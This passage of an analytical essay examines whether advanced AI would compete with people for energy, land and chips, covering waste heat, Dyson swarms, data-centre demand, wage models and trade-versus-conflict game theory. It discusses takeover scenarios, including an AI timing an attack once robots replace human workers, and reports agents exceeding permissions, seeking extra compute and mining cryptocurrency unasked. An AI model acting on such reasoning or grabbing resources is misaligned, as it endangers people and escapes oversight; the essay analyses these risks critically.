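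| Industrial heat compared with today's energy use | Doublings from today | Average warming | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 times | 9 | 6 °C | Biodiversity could collapse worldwide |
| 1,050 times | 10 | 12 °C | Heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals |
| 4,300 times | 12 | 42 °C | The oceans could start losing their water to space |
| 5,900 times | 12.5 | 54 °C | Industrial heat equals absorbed sunlight |

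At the 2% yearly growth typical of the industrial era, humanity would reach the first row in about 300 years. An AI-run industry that doubled every year would get there in nine years and threaten the oceans three years later. The oceans' slow warming would delay some of this. But the model leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, so Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the final temperature.

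Industrial expansion could therefore kill people even if the AI wanted none of their land. Fusion plants take up very little space, but their heat spreads across the planet. Solar power causes less extra warming, because much of the light a panel catches would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that it adds at most about 30% as much heat for the same energy captured. Even so, covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would raise its average temperature by some 27 °C, and crops would die from lack of sunlight long before that.

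The conditions in the first few rows would be less dangerous to machines than to people, because chips can tolerate far more heat. An AI could therefore keep running for some time after the heat had become deadly to people. This is the most convincing physical way that an AI indifferent to humans could cause their extinction. Christiano also considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a more plausible danger than losing sunlight to a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors that catches most of the Sun's light.

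An AI that wanted to keep people alive could delay the point at which industrial heat overheats Earth. It could put a shade in space to block mainly the infrared part of sunlight, which plants don't use, making room for more industrial heat. It could also move its industry into space, where machines can add radiators as they add computers. Energy use on Earth could double about 12 times from today's level before the planet overheated badly, whereas the Sun's full output would allow 44 doublings. Balbi and Lingam also mention moving heavy industry to planets and moons where there is no life to harm.

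So heat would eventually force a growing industry off the planet, which supports part of what Rees and Schmidhuber expect. But the heat gives machines no reason of their own to leave before the ninth doubling, although people need them to leave by then.

### Does computing belong in the cold?

Heat also sets a limit on computing itself. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the disorder that this removes has to go somewhere else. Landauer's bound gives the smallest amount of energy that the computer must release as heat in the process:

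E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the heat sink. At 300 K the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, it is about 110 times lower. Today's chips use many thousands of times more energy than the bound requires, but an AI with much better technology might get close to it.

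Refrigeration doesn't get around the bound, because even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy to pump heat out to warm surroundings as the computer saves by running cold. The most efficient way to cool the computer is to connect it to the coldest natural heat sink available (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković 2017, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*). Reversible computing avoids most of the energy needed for erasure by running its steps backwards to clear its memory. But heat and other disturbances still cause errors, and correcting them requires some erasing.

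Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible should gather resources and then aestivate, or lie dormant through the hot period, until the universe is colder. The universe cools as it expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years its background temperature will settle at around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule used then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. They suggest that this may be why nobody has seen any aliens.

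An AI that planned to sleep for a trillion years might still be dangerous to live near. It would collect its resources before going to sleep, and it would have a reason to stop natural processes, such as the shining of stars, from wasting them.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for space to cool until very late. Most matter in today's universe could absorb more disorder, whereas the argument for waiting assumes that only the background radiation can. An ideal engine running between two objects at different temperatures can power the erasing and put the disorder into the colder one until their temperatures match. One bit of remaining order erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space. A civilisation would gain by waiting only after it controlled all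 the matter within reach and had used up every such temperature difference.

The reply seems right for the universe as it is now. It implies that even lukewarm, inert matter is useful, which gives machines less reason to ignore dull planets. The two papers disagree about when a civilisation should use its resources, but both expect it to collect them first.

Another disadvantage of cold places is that computing there is slower. A radiator at temperature T gives off heat in proportion to T⁴, and erasing a bit uses energy in proportion to T, so the number of erasures per second for each square metre of radiator is proportional to T³. Cooling from 300 to 30 K lets each joule erase ten times as many bits but cuts the rate of erasure per square metre a thousandfold. An AI that could wait might therefore prefer the outer Solar System, but one that needed results soon would have reason to build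 somewhere warmer and closer to the Sun.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg work through a plan for builders in a hurry. They propose to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, using the following steps:

1. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power launches rock into space, at 9 megajoules per kilogram.
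3. Factories turn half of the rock into mirrors and other collectors, which takes five years.
4. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it launches more rock.

Sunlight is nearly seven times as strong at Mercury's distance from the Sun as at Earth's, so the first square kilometre of solar collectors would supply about 3 gigawatts. Over five years, that power would launch enough material from Mercury to build almost 700 square kilometres of collectors. About six such rounds of growth would cover a whole sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, an area of some 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be completely dismantled in just over 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

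They say that the details matter little as long as each round of collectors supplies enough energy to build a bigger one. The details may matter little to whether the swarm gets built, but they do affect how long it takes. Going from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes 55 doublings. Their assumptions imply more than one doubling a year, whereas a doubling time of five years would make the project take about 275 years.

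thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calls this kind of engineering exercise fun but easy to criticise, and heat is one obvious difficulty. For every 9 megajoules that the plan spends on launching a kilogram of rock, it spends another 81 on processing or loses them as waste. Some 10 to 15 megajoules would be enough to boil the rock away. Nearly all the processing would therefore have to happen in orbit, in factories with enormous radiators of their own.

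The plan also depends on a fully automated industry on Mercury, and its first machines would have to come from Earth. An AI that controlled Earth's industry would have about 20 terawatts, nearly 7,000 times the output of the first array. If it could put that capacity to work in space, it could skip up to 13 of the 55 doublings. An AI in a hurry would therefore have a strong reason to use Earth's factories at the start, even if it had no use for Earth's rock.

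A swarm might not need much rock from anywhere. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan provides enough material for iron sheets half a millimetre thick, but they note that a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over struts, would be enough. The film alone would take about 0.1% of Mercury's mass, or a seventh of the asteroid belt's.

Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once an AI has enclosed the Sun with solar collectors. Earth may not freeze, because the collectors' waste heat would still reach it as infrared, but plants can't grow on infrared. Even if the collectors took nothing from Earth, they could kill nearly everything on it unless their builders left a gap for Earth's sunlight.

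## What the AI industry takes from shared supplies, and what economic models predict

The AI industry already competes with people for electricity, memory chips and building land, though on a far smaller scale than a Dyson swarm would. It takes a small share of the supply of most things it uses. Other users suffer mainly where supply can't grow as fast as the industry's demand, and some economists think machines could one day make such shortages permanent.

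### How much data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a figure from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Many of these data centres have little to do with AI. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh by 2030. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports a slightly higher forecast of about 1,000 TWh from the IEA's latest annual outlook.

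Estimates for the other supplies are rougher.

| Supply | What data centres use | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 485 TWh in 2025 | 1.7% |
| Fresh water | About 560 billion litres a year | Under 0.1% of what people use up |
| Land | About 4,900 km², if solar farms supplied all the electricity | 0.03% of the area of cropland |
| Copper | Around half a million tonnes a year | 1–2% |
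| Memory chips | Supply agreements and AI orders | About half of capacity |

The water figure is a 2025 IEA estimate, and most of that water is used to generate electricity rather than cool servers. The land figure assumes that a square metre of solar farm yields about 100 kilowatt-hours a year.

World averages can hide serious local shortages. A large data centre cooled by evaporation can use as much water as a town, which matters far more in a dry county than in a wet one. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts of power, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these projects will probably never go ahead.

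More efficient machines haven't reduced the AI industry's total electricity use. The IEA finds that the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people were using AI, and some newer uses, such as video generation and agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. So even an AI running close to Landauer's bound might not leave any more energy for people.

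### What other people pay for power

The best evidence on electricity bills comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for nearly a fifth of Americans. Its territory includes northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres. Besides buying electricity, PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. The price of this promise, called capacity, rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. In a report for New Jersey's regulator, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, Oxenham and Youchak (2026) attribute the unprecedented prices to rapid growth in demand, largely from data centres, and to obstacles that slow the building of new power plants.

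PJM's independent market monitor found that data centres had added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions (Utility Dive, 2026), or 46% of the total, according to a separate Utility Dive report. Much of the money pays for power that nobody is using yet, because forecasts of data centre demand raised the price for everyone else. In the December 2025 auction, data centres accounted for $6.5 billion, of which $6.2 billion was for data centres that didn't exist but might open by the delivery year starting in June 2027, according to Utility Dive.

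But data centres didn't cause most of the recent rise in the region's power costs. Monitoring Analytics (2026), the market monitor, calculates that wholesale power cost 50.3% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Capacity charges linked to data centres made up about 9% of the 2026 price, which can explain little more than a quarter of the increase. The true effect of data centres is larger, because the 9% leaves out their effect on the prices of electricity itself and of transmission. But other causes must have contributed. War in the Middle East, for example, disrupted gas markets and made electricity more expensive to generate in many countries.

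Data centres can lower electricity prices where a grid has power to spare. A power company has to pay for its plants and cables however much electricity it sells, so a large, steady customer can reduce what each of the others pays towards them. The IEA compares this with an airline that can charge less on a route when its planes are reliably full.

### The memory shortage

AI has affected other buyers most through memory chips. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips and takes up roughly three times as much silicon wafer per bit as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. The same few companies make both, so when they switch production lines to high-bandwidth memory, which is more profitable, they have less capacity for ordinary memory.

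Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). In its December 2026 forecast, IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025, and another 16.5% more in 2027. It expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were already 22% lower than a year before, a record drop according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

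The forecast doesn't mean that every phone will cost 29% more. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no phone changes price. IDC's percentages imply an average of about $455 in 2025 and $682 in 2027. Over the same period, phones under $200 should fall from 42% of shipments to 19%. If those phones cost $130 on average, their decline alone would raise the average to about $585. (This somewhat overstates the effect, because some of the missing phones are the same models at prices above $200.)

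People who can afford only a cheap phone lose the most. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027 and shipments of Android phones, which include nearly all the cheap ones, to fall by 15.8%. AI companies outbid phone makers for memory without intending to deprive poorer people of phones.

IDC expects the memory shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, though new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. People can run short of a product even when its raw material is plentiful. Silicon is one of the most common elements in Earth's crust, but a memory factory takes years to build.

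### Why data centres are built near people

Companies have put most data centres near cities because a strong grid, fast fibre-optic cables, water and skilled workers are easier to find there.

The electricity grid is usually the most important shared supply. A data centre with its own gas plant needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. In AI data centres, demand can change by more than half of the rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a site with its own plant has to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. A grid spreads these problems over many power plants and customers, so most data centre operators prefer to connect to one. Some companies still build their own gas plants because they would otherwise wait years for a connection.

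Cables matter because data take time to travel. A signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, which is too slow for some financial and gaming services but hardly noticeable in a conversation with a chatbot. Northern Virginia had one of the internet's first major exchange points, and each new data centre there added computers for the next one to connect to. A large site also needs thousands of electricians and builders during construction and perhaps a few hundred staff afterwards. The resulting demand for land has led developers to pay several million dollars an acre in Loudoun County, at the centre of the Virginia cluster, far more than most housebuilders could offer.

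Present-day computing therefore uses many of the things that people use, some of them only because people have already built them. The grid and cables near Washington are there because millions of people and businesses use them. Training an AI model doesn't require a quick connection to customers, and companies have begun to put very large training sites in places like west Texas, where land and energy are cheap. An AI that could build its own power lines and repair its own machines would have less reason to choose Virginia. It might still want flat land, rivers and ore, which people also need but didn't make.

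### People make these choices

The behaviour of the AI industry is only indirect evidence about what advanced AI would want. People decide where to build and how much to pay, in order to serve customers and earn profits. If the price of power doubled, a company might cancel a project, but no model would try to stop it merely because it needed the electricity. The figures show which supplies are useful for computing with today's technology, but they don't show whether an AI would take them.

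Tests of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 address that question more directly, with mixed results. Most agents given an ordinary task finish it and stop, without gathering money or computing power they don't need. Some have exceeded their permissions or tried to get more time or computing power, especially when researchers told them to achieve a goal whatever it took or when training rewarded only the result. A team at Alibaba reported that an agent in training had used some of its processors to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. These cases show that agents can behave this way, but not that the behaviour is common or comes from a lasting desire for resources.

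These tests also work poorly for open-ended goals. An agent booking a flight clearly doesn't need a second server, but an agent maximising a company's profit can always use more money, so no amount is more than its task requires. Companies have good reason to give AI open-ended jobs like this, and an AI doing one could bid for land and power as human managers do now. Economists use models to study what happens as the number of such bidders grows.

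### Machines that compete for a fixed supply

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have modelled an economy in which machines can replace human workers. They write total output as

Y = F(K, H + M).

K is capital, such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. H and M are added together because an employer doesn't care which does the work. The wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If the number of machine workers rises while K stays the same, each worker has less equipment and the wage falls. What the existing workers lose goes to the owners of the equipment.

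This loss may be temporary, because machines can also make more equipment. If the stock of equipment grows in proportion to the labour force, the wage returns to its old level. People then receive a much smaller share of a much larger economy, but they can buy as much as before. The result is worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Its owners then collect most of the gains, and the wage keeps falling as machines multiply.

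A small example shows how far it can fall. Suppose that output depends only on plots of land, T, and workers of either kind, L, with

Y = √(T × L).

In a competitive market with this formula, workers and landowners each get half of the output. The wage is therefore Y/(2L) and the rent on each plot is Y/(2T). There are 100 people and 100 plots, and a person needs 0.2 units of output to survive.

| Machine workers | Output | Wage | Rent per plot | Income of a worker who owns one plot |
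|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2,400 | 500 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 5.05 |

One person's wage pays the rent on one plot at the start, but by the last row the rent takes the wages of 100 people. Someone who owns no land can no longer live on a wage once there are more than 525 machine workers, even though the economy then produces two and a half times as much as it did without them. Meanwhile, someone who owns one plot gets steadily richer.

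Wages stop falling when they reach the cost of building and running a machine that does the same work, since nobody would add more machines after that. So the danger depends on whether a machine worker costs less to maintain than a person, and on whether machines can do every job. If customers still wanted human nurses or musicians, those people could earn much more than the table suggests.

Crops already compete with solar panels for land in this way. Solar developers in the United States often offer farmers around $1,000 an acre each year, while ordinary cropland rents for about $160. The world has roughly 1,900 square metres of cropland per person, and solar panels on that area would supply about 22 kilowatts, enough to run a rack of servers. Panels haven't displaced much farming so far because people's demand for electricity is limited, but a growing number of machines could keep raising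 demand.

People have also died because others could outbid them for food. In the Bengal famine of 1943, wartime spending helped push the price of rice far beyond what farm labourers could afford, and two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply was only slightly smaller than usual that year. Historians still dispute the harvest figures, but few doubt that many families starved while there was rice in the shops.

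In a later set of conference slides, *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) treats people and AIs as two populations that both need resources to maintain themselves and multiply. He calls the result a "Malthusian race", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. People turn food and housing into more people about as efficiently as they always have, while the amount of computing that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. At first people would gain from trade, because machines mostly need things like silicon that few people would miss. Later both sides would bid for land and energy. The human population could then fall without starvation, because many people might decide that they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for children.

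### Critch's production web

Machines in this model still buy what they use from whoever owns it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how people might also lose control of the market. "Multipolar" means involving many powerful AI systems instead of one.

In Critch's story, companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until the group can operate without outside companies. Critch calls this network the production web. For years it sells people excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators struggle to show that anyone is being harmed. By the time people realise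 the firms aren't working in their interest, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then gradually run out, because the machines can do without them.

Nobody in the story intends this. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Software might replace engineers before managers, or banks might automate instead of being bypassed, and the story would end the same way. Critch concludes that making each AI safe may not be enough unless somebody also reduces the competitive pressure on the companies that use them.

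An oxygen shortage is the least plausible threat, because the atmosphere holds so much oxygen that people would run out of farmland and clean water long before they ran out of air.

A more serious objection came up in the discussion of the post. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, and they wanted food as it became scarce, the AI would work as hard to secure it as to build factories. An AI that didn't would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and competition wouldn't be the real explanation. Critch replied that shareholders might gradually give up control themselves. Regular meetings with a human board would slow a company down, so each board would tell its AI to act without consulting it, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same. Fishing fleets can empty a sea in much the same way, even though every captain would prefer a limit on catches.

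That story is believable as an account of how people might lose influence, but less convincing as an account of how they would all die. The boards would have to keep making the same mistake while their own food ran out, and hunger would give owners a strong reason to slow down. Critch answers that companies pursuing only growth would outcompete the rest, though other researchers think keeping people alive would cost too little for that to matter. The story is most plausible if most people have already lost their income, as in the model with fixed land, or if the AIs never shared their owners' goals.

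### More supply, regulation and ownership

In the example with 100 plots, the wage depends only on land per worker. Technology that made each plot four times as productive would double the wage in the last row, from 0.05 to 0.10. Bringing it back to 0.50 would take a hundredfold improvement, because there are a hundred times as many workers as at the start. More supply therefore keeps wages from falling only if it grows as fast as the number of machines. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a shortage of land would at least encourage researchers to find ways to use less of it.

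Energy companies have responded to AI in this way, but slowly. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that planned deals for small nuclear reactors have grown from 25 to 45 gigawatts. But IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines, transformers, grid connections, power lines and memory among the bottlenecks slowing data centre expansion. Oxenham and Youchak note that investors also hesitate to build power plants in PJM's region, partly because nobody knows how much electricity data centres will need.

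These shortages will probably ease within years, since people can build more turbines and memory factories. The supply of land on Earth is fixed, but the option of operating in space could limit what machines would pay for it. If solar power in orbit cost only slightly more than solar power on the ground, a machine would gain little from outbidding a farmer for a field.

Governments can also decide who pays. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) reports that American regulators have ordered PJM to write rules making data centres pay their fair share, and that some states have imposed fees on technology companies. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* describes a government statement telling PJM to buy new power capacity for data centres, charge the cost first to the utilities that serve them, and keep a cap on capacity prices for two more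 auctions. These measures can work as long as companies obey the law. But in one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

In these models, ownership protects people best. In the last row of the table, the 100 plots earn a total rent of 500. A 20% tax on that rent would give each of the 100 people 1 unit, as much as a worker with a plot earned before there were any machines. The tax wouldn't reduce output, because it wouldn't change the amount of land. Without a tax like this, ownership protects only owners, and most of the world's people have little land and few shares.

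Korinek and Stiglitz expect many landowners to sell their land, because AIs could earn more from it and would offer a high price, and because people tend to be less patient than AIs. They suggest that governments might have to create something like a human reservation within a machine economy, by forbidding such sales and guaranteeing people a permanent supply of energy.

Someone has to defend a reservation's borders. The less intelligent party can sometimes enforce its property rights, and people might do so for a while by threatening to switch the machines off. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt this would work against superintelligence, and compare people to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

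## Whether people would still be useful to advanced AI

An AI that depended on human work would have a reason to keep workers alive and fed, even if it didn't care about them. Today's systems depend completely on that work. But machines will probably be able to do it some years after robots become good enough to build more robots. The other uses that writers have proposed for people are mostly weaker reasons to keep them alive.

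### Power and spare parts

Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. Processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires a worldwide supply chain in which only a few companies can do each step. Much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

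An AI might work out how to do all this by itself. AI Impacts argues that the AI couldn't be sure of succeeding without practice, and that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force skilled workers to carry on, but it would need a great many of them to cooperate, in many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

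This is a good argument against a sudden massacre today, but it only gives an AI a reason to wait. A reader's comment under the post objects that what matters is how long the dependence would last, and that the post overlooks partial solutions an AI could easily find. Without operators and fuel deliveries, most of the grid would probably fail within days, so an AI would have to prepare solar farms and batteries for its data centres in advance. The chips would last longer. At the 9% yearly loss that Forethought assumed for processors in orbit that nobody repairs, about half would still work after seven years. The AI would have roughly that long to rebuild a chip industry using robots, on a small scale at first.

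Robots can't yet do all the factory and repair work that people do. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that language models now run robot arms and fly drones, and that other AI systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. But factory work needs very high reliability. A robot that got each step of a 50-step job right 99% of the time would finish the job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Folding laundry is also much easier than repairing a turbine that has failed in an unfamiliar way.

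AI may make human workers more useful before it replaces them. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to master office work first and then direct people who work with their hands. An AI might monitor workers through the cameras and microphones on their phones and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, a total increase of about tenfold.

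Robots would then take over the physical work too. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with plenty of AI labour it could double in about a year. There are a little over 4 million industrial robots now, so reaching a billion would take eight doublings, or eight years at that pace. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, which is within the range they consider likely, it would take five years.

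Binder reaches a similar speed by a different method, using American records of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double in size in about a year. Owners would have a strong reason to automate, because a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee would pay for itself in six weeks. Even so, Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the early boom, since there would be few robots at first and a great deal to build.

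People might remain essential for a few tasks that machines couldn't do, but this would slow the machines less than it seems. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By then, machines would probably have learned the remaining tasks.

### Hot dogs, buns and horses

Machines that were better than humans at every job might still gain from employing people, because of comparative advantage: two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

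| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Yudkowsky's arithmetic is correct, and both countries save time even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

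But the example assumes that Sylvania's workers will always exist, without Freedonia giving anything up. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If taking Sylvania's fields would save it two, it would gain more by taking them, which is consistent with the rule. Yudkowsky gives the case of Europeans who took Native Americans' land, because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

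The same comparison applies to the land that feeds people. Solar panels on one person's share of the world's cropland could supply 22 kilowatts, worth about $9,600 a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, before subtracting the cost of the panels. If an AI could take the land and had no better place for its panels, a person's work would have to be worth more than that a year to justify leaving the land as cropland.

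Horses show what can happen when a worker's keep costs more than the work is worth. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day, and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, so a farmer with three acres to plough should have the horse plough one of them, freeing the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer is better off without it.

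For a long time, new technology created more work for horses. A horse towing a boat from a towpath could pull 50 times as much as one on a road. Railways nearly eliminated the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester within three years, but the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901 because horses were needed to carry goods to and from the stations. As late as 1915, a booklet advertising tractors told farmers they would always need some horses for light jobs.

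Tractors and lorries ended this pattern because, after decades of improvement, they could do nearly everything a horse could. According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. The cropland that fed such animals shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers used most of the freed land to produce food and fibre for people.

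Yudkowsky's image of horses going to the glue factory is somewhat misleading about how the number of horses fell. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and the share never reached half. Many farmers kept their old horses out of affection, so the population must have shrunk largely because farmers bred fewer horses. By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, nearly all for recreation.

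The comparison with horses is also a poor guide to how people would lose their place in the economy, because horses never owned the farms, whereas people own nearly everything now. But it does show that comparative advantage can't guarantee that workers will earn enough to cover their upkeep.

### What the work would pay

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues that people couldn't keep even some essential jobs to themselves, because the number of people is limited. If people alone made one necessary product and machines made everything else, the supply of everything else would keep growing but the supply of that product wouldn't. To keep growing, the economy would have to let machines make that product too. People could still work alongside the machines, but employers would pay them no more than the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

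That limit could be high at first. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second. If a chip that does 10¹⁵ rents for $2 an hour, imitating a brain would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and an AI may need far fewer calculations than a brain to do the same job. Some inessential work, such as live music or hospitality, might remain entirely human, though it would pay less than the limit.

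Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their pre-AI level. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and live as they did before, so they wouldn't accept less. This argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce things. If land and energy are scarce too, the zone has to compete with machines for them, as the workers did in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the energy supply and people would earn more from the land they own, though that income depends on people keeping their land.

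Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic. It points out that people can always find work by accepting a low enough wage, but that the wage may not buy enough food. In an economy of people alone, starvation would make workers scarce and push wages back up, but machines could fill the jobs instead. The article's guess is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, state benefits or charity without being useful to the machines.

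### Would trade pay better than fighting?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the strongest case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that people and AIs are heading for conflict partly because AIs have no legal rights. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the law will help the company. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who understand this have a reason to attack before it does.

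In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. If each trade then brings both sides 3 points, and they can keep trading indefinitely, 1,667 trades bring each side more than a successful attack would.

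Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed to make peace the better choice. With their own numbers, this isn't always true. If each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades adds up to only 3,000 points, which is less than the AI would gain by attacking. Peace can be worth more only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The numbers are only illustrative, but an AI in a hurry, perhaps because it was racing other AIs, might reasonably prefer to attack.

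The model also requires that neither side know when the trading will end. An AI that expected robots to replace its human workers in ten years would know roughly when. It could trade for ten years and then attack, and people who expected this would again have a reason to strike first.

Whether trade could last depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live and it can pay them with things like vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy, it will do the work itself, using less energy than people need, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then let people starve. They suggest that a powerful AI would fix an energy shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors. But fusion wouldn't help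 with waste heat, so industry growing fast on Earth would still reach a limit that affects people too.

Even the stronger side can suffer losses in a war, so both sides may do better with a deal. Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of everything and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% on average, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% and people 4%, so people could still keep up to 24% under a deal. But if the AI were certain to win a war that destroyed only 1%, it would gain by attacking unless people settled for less than 1%. Salib and Goldstein agree that giving an AI rights would not restrain it if it could win with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade.

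Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is about people, and neither group in those cases could cheaply replace the other's workers with machines. Trade therefore seems more likely to prevent conflict with AIs that still need human workers than with advanced AIs that could replace them.

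*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that secure rights might outlast AIs' need for people because AIs would want the same rules to protect them from one another. This is plausible if there are many AIs of similar strength. But they could respect one another's property without respecting people's, much as European governments in the 1880s recognised one another's claims to African land while ignoring the Africans who lived there. People would be safer if the weaker AIs feared that, once people's property had been taken, theirs might be taken next.

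### People as batteries and computers

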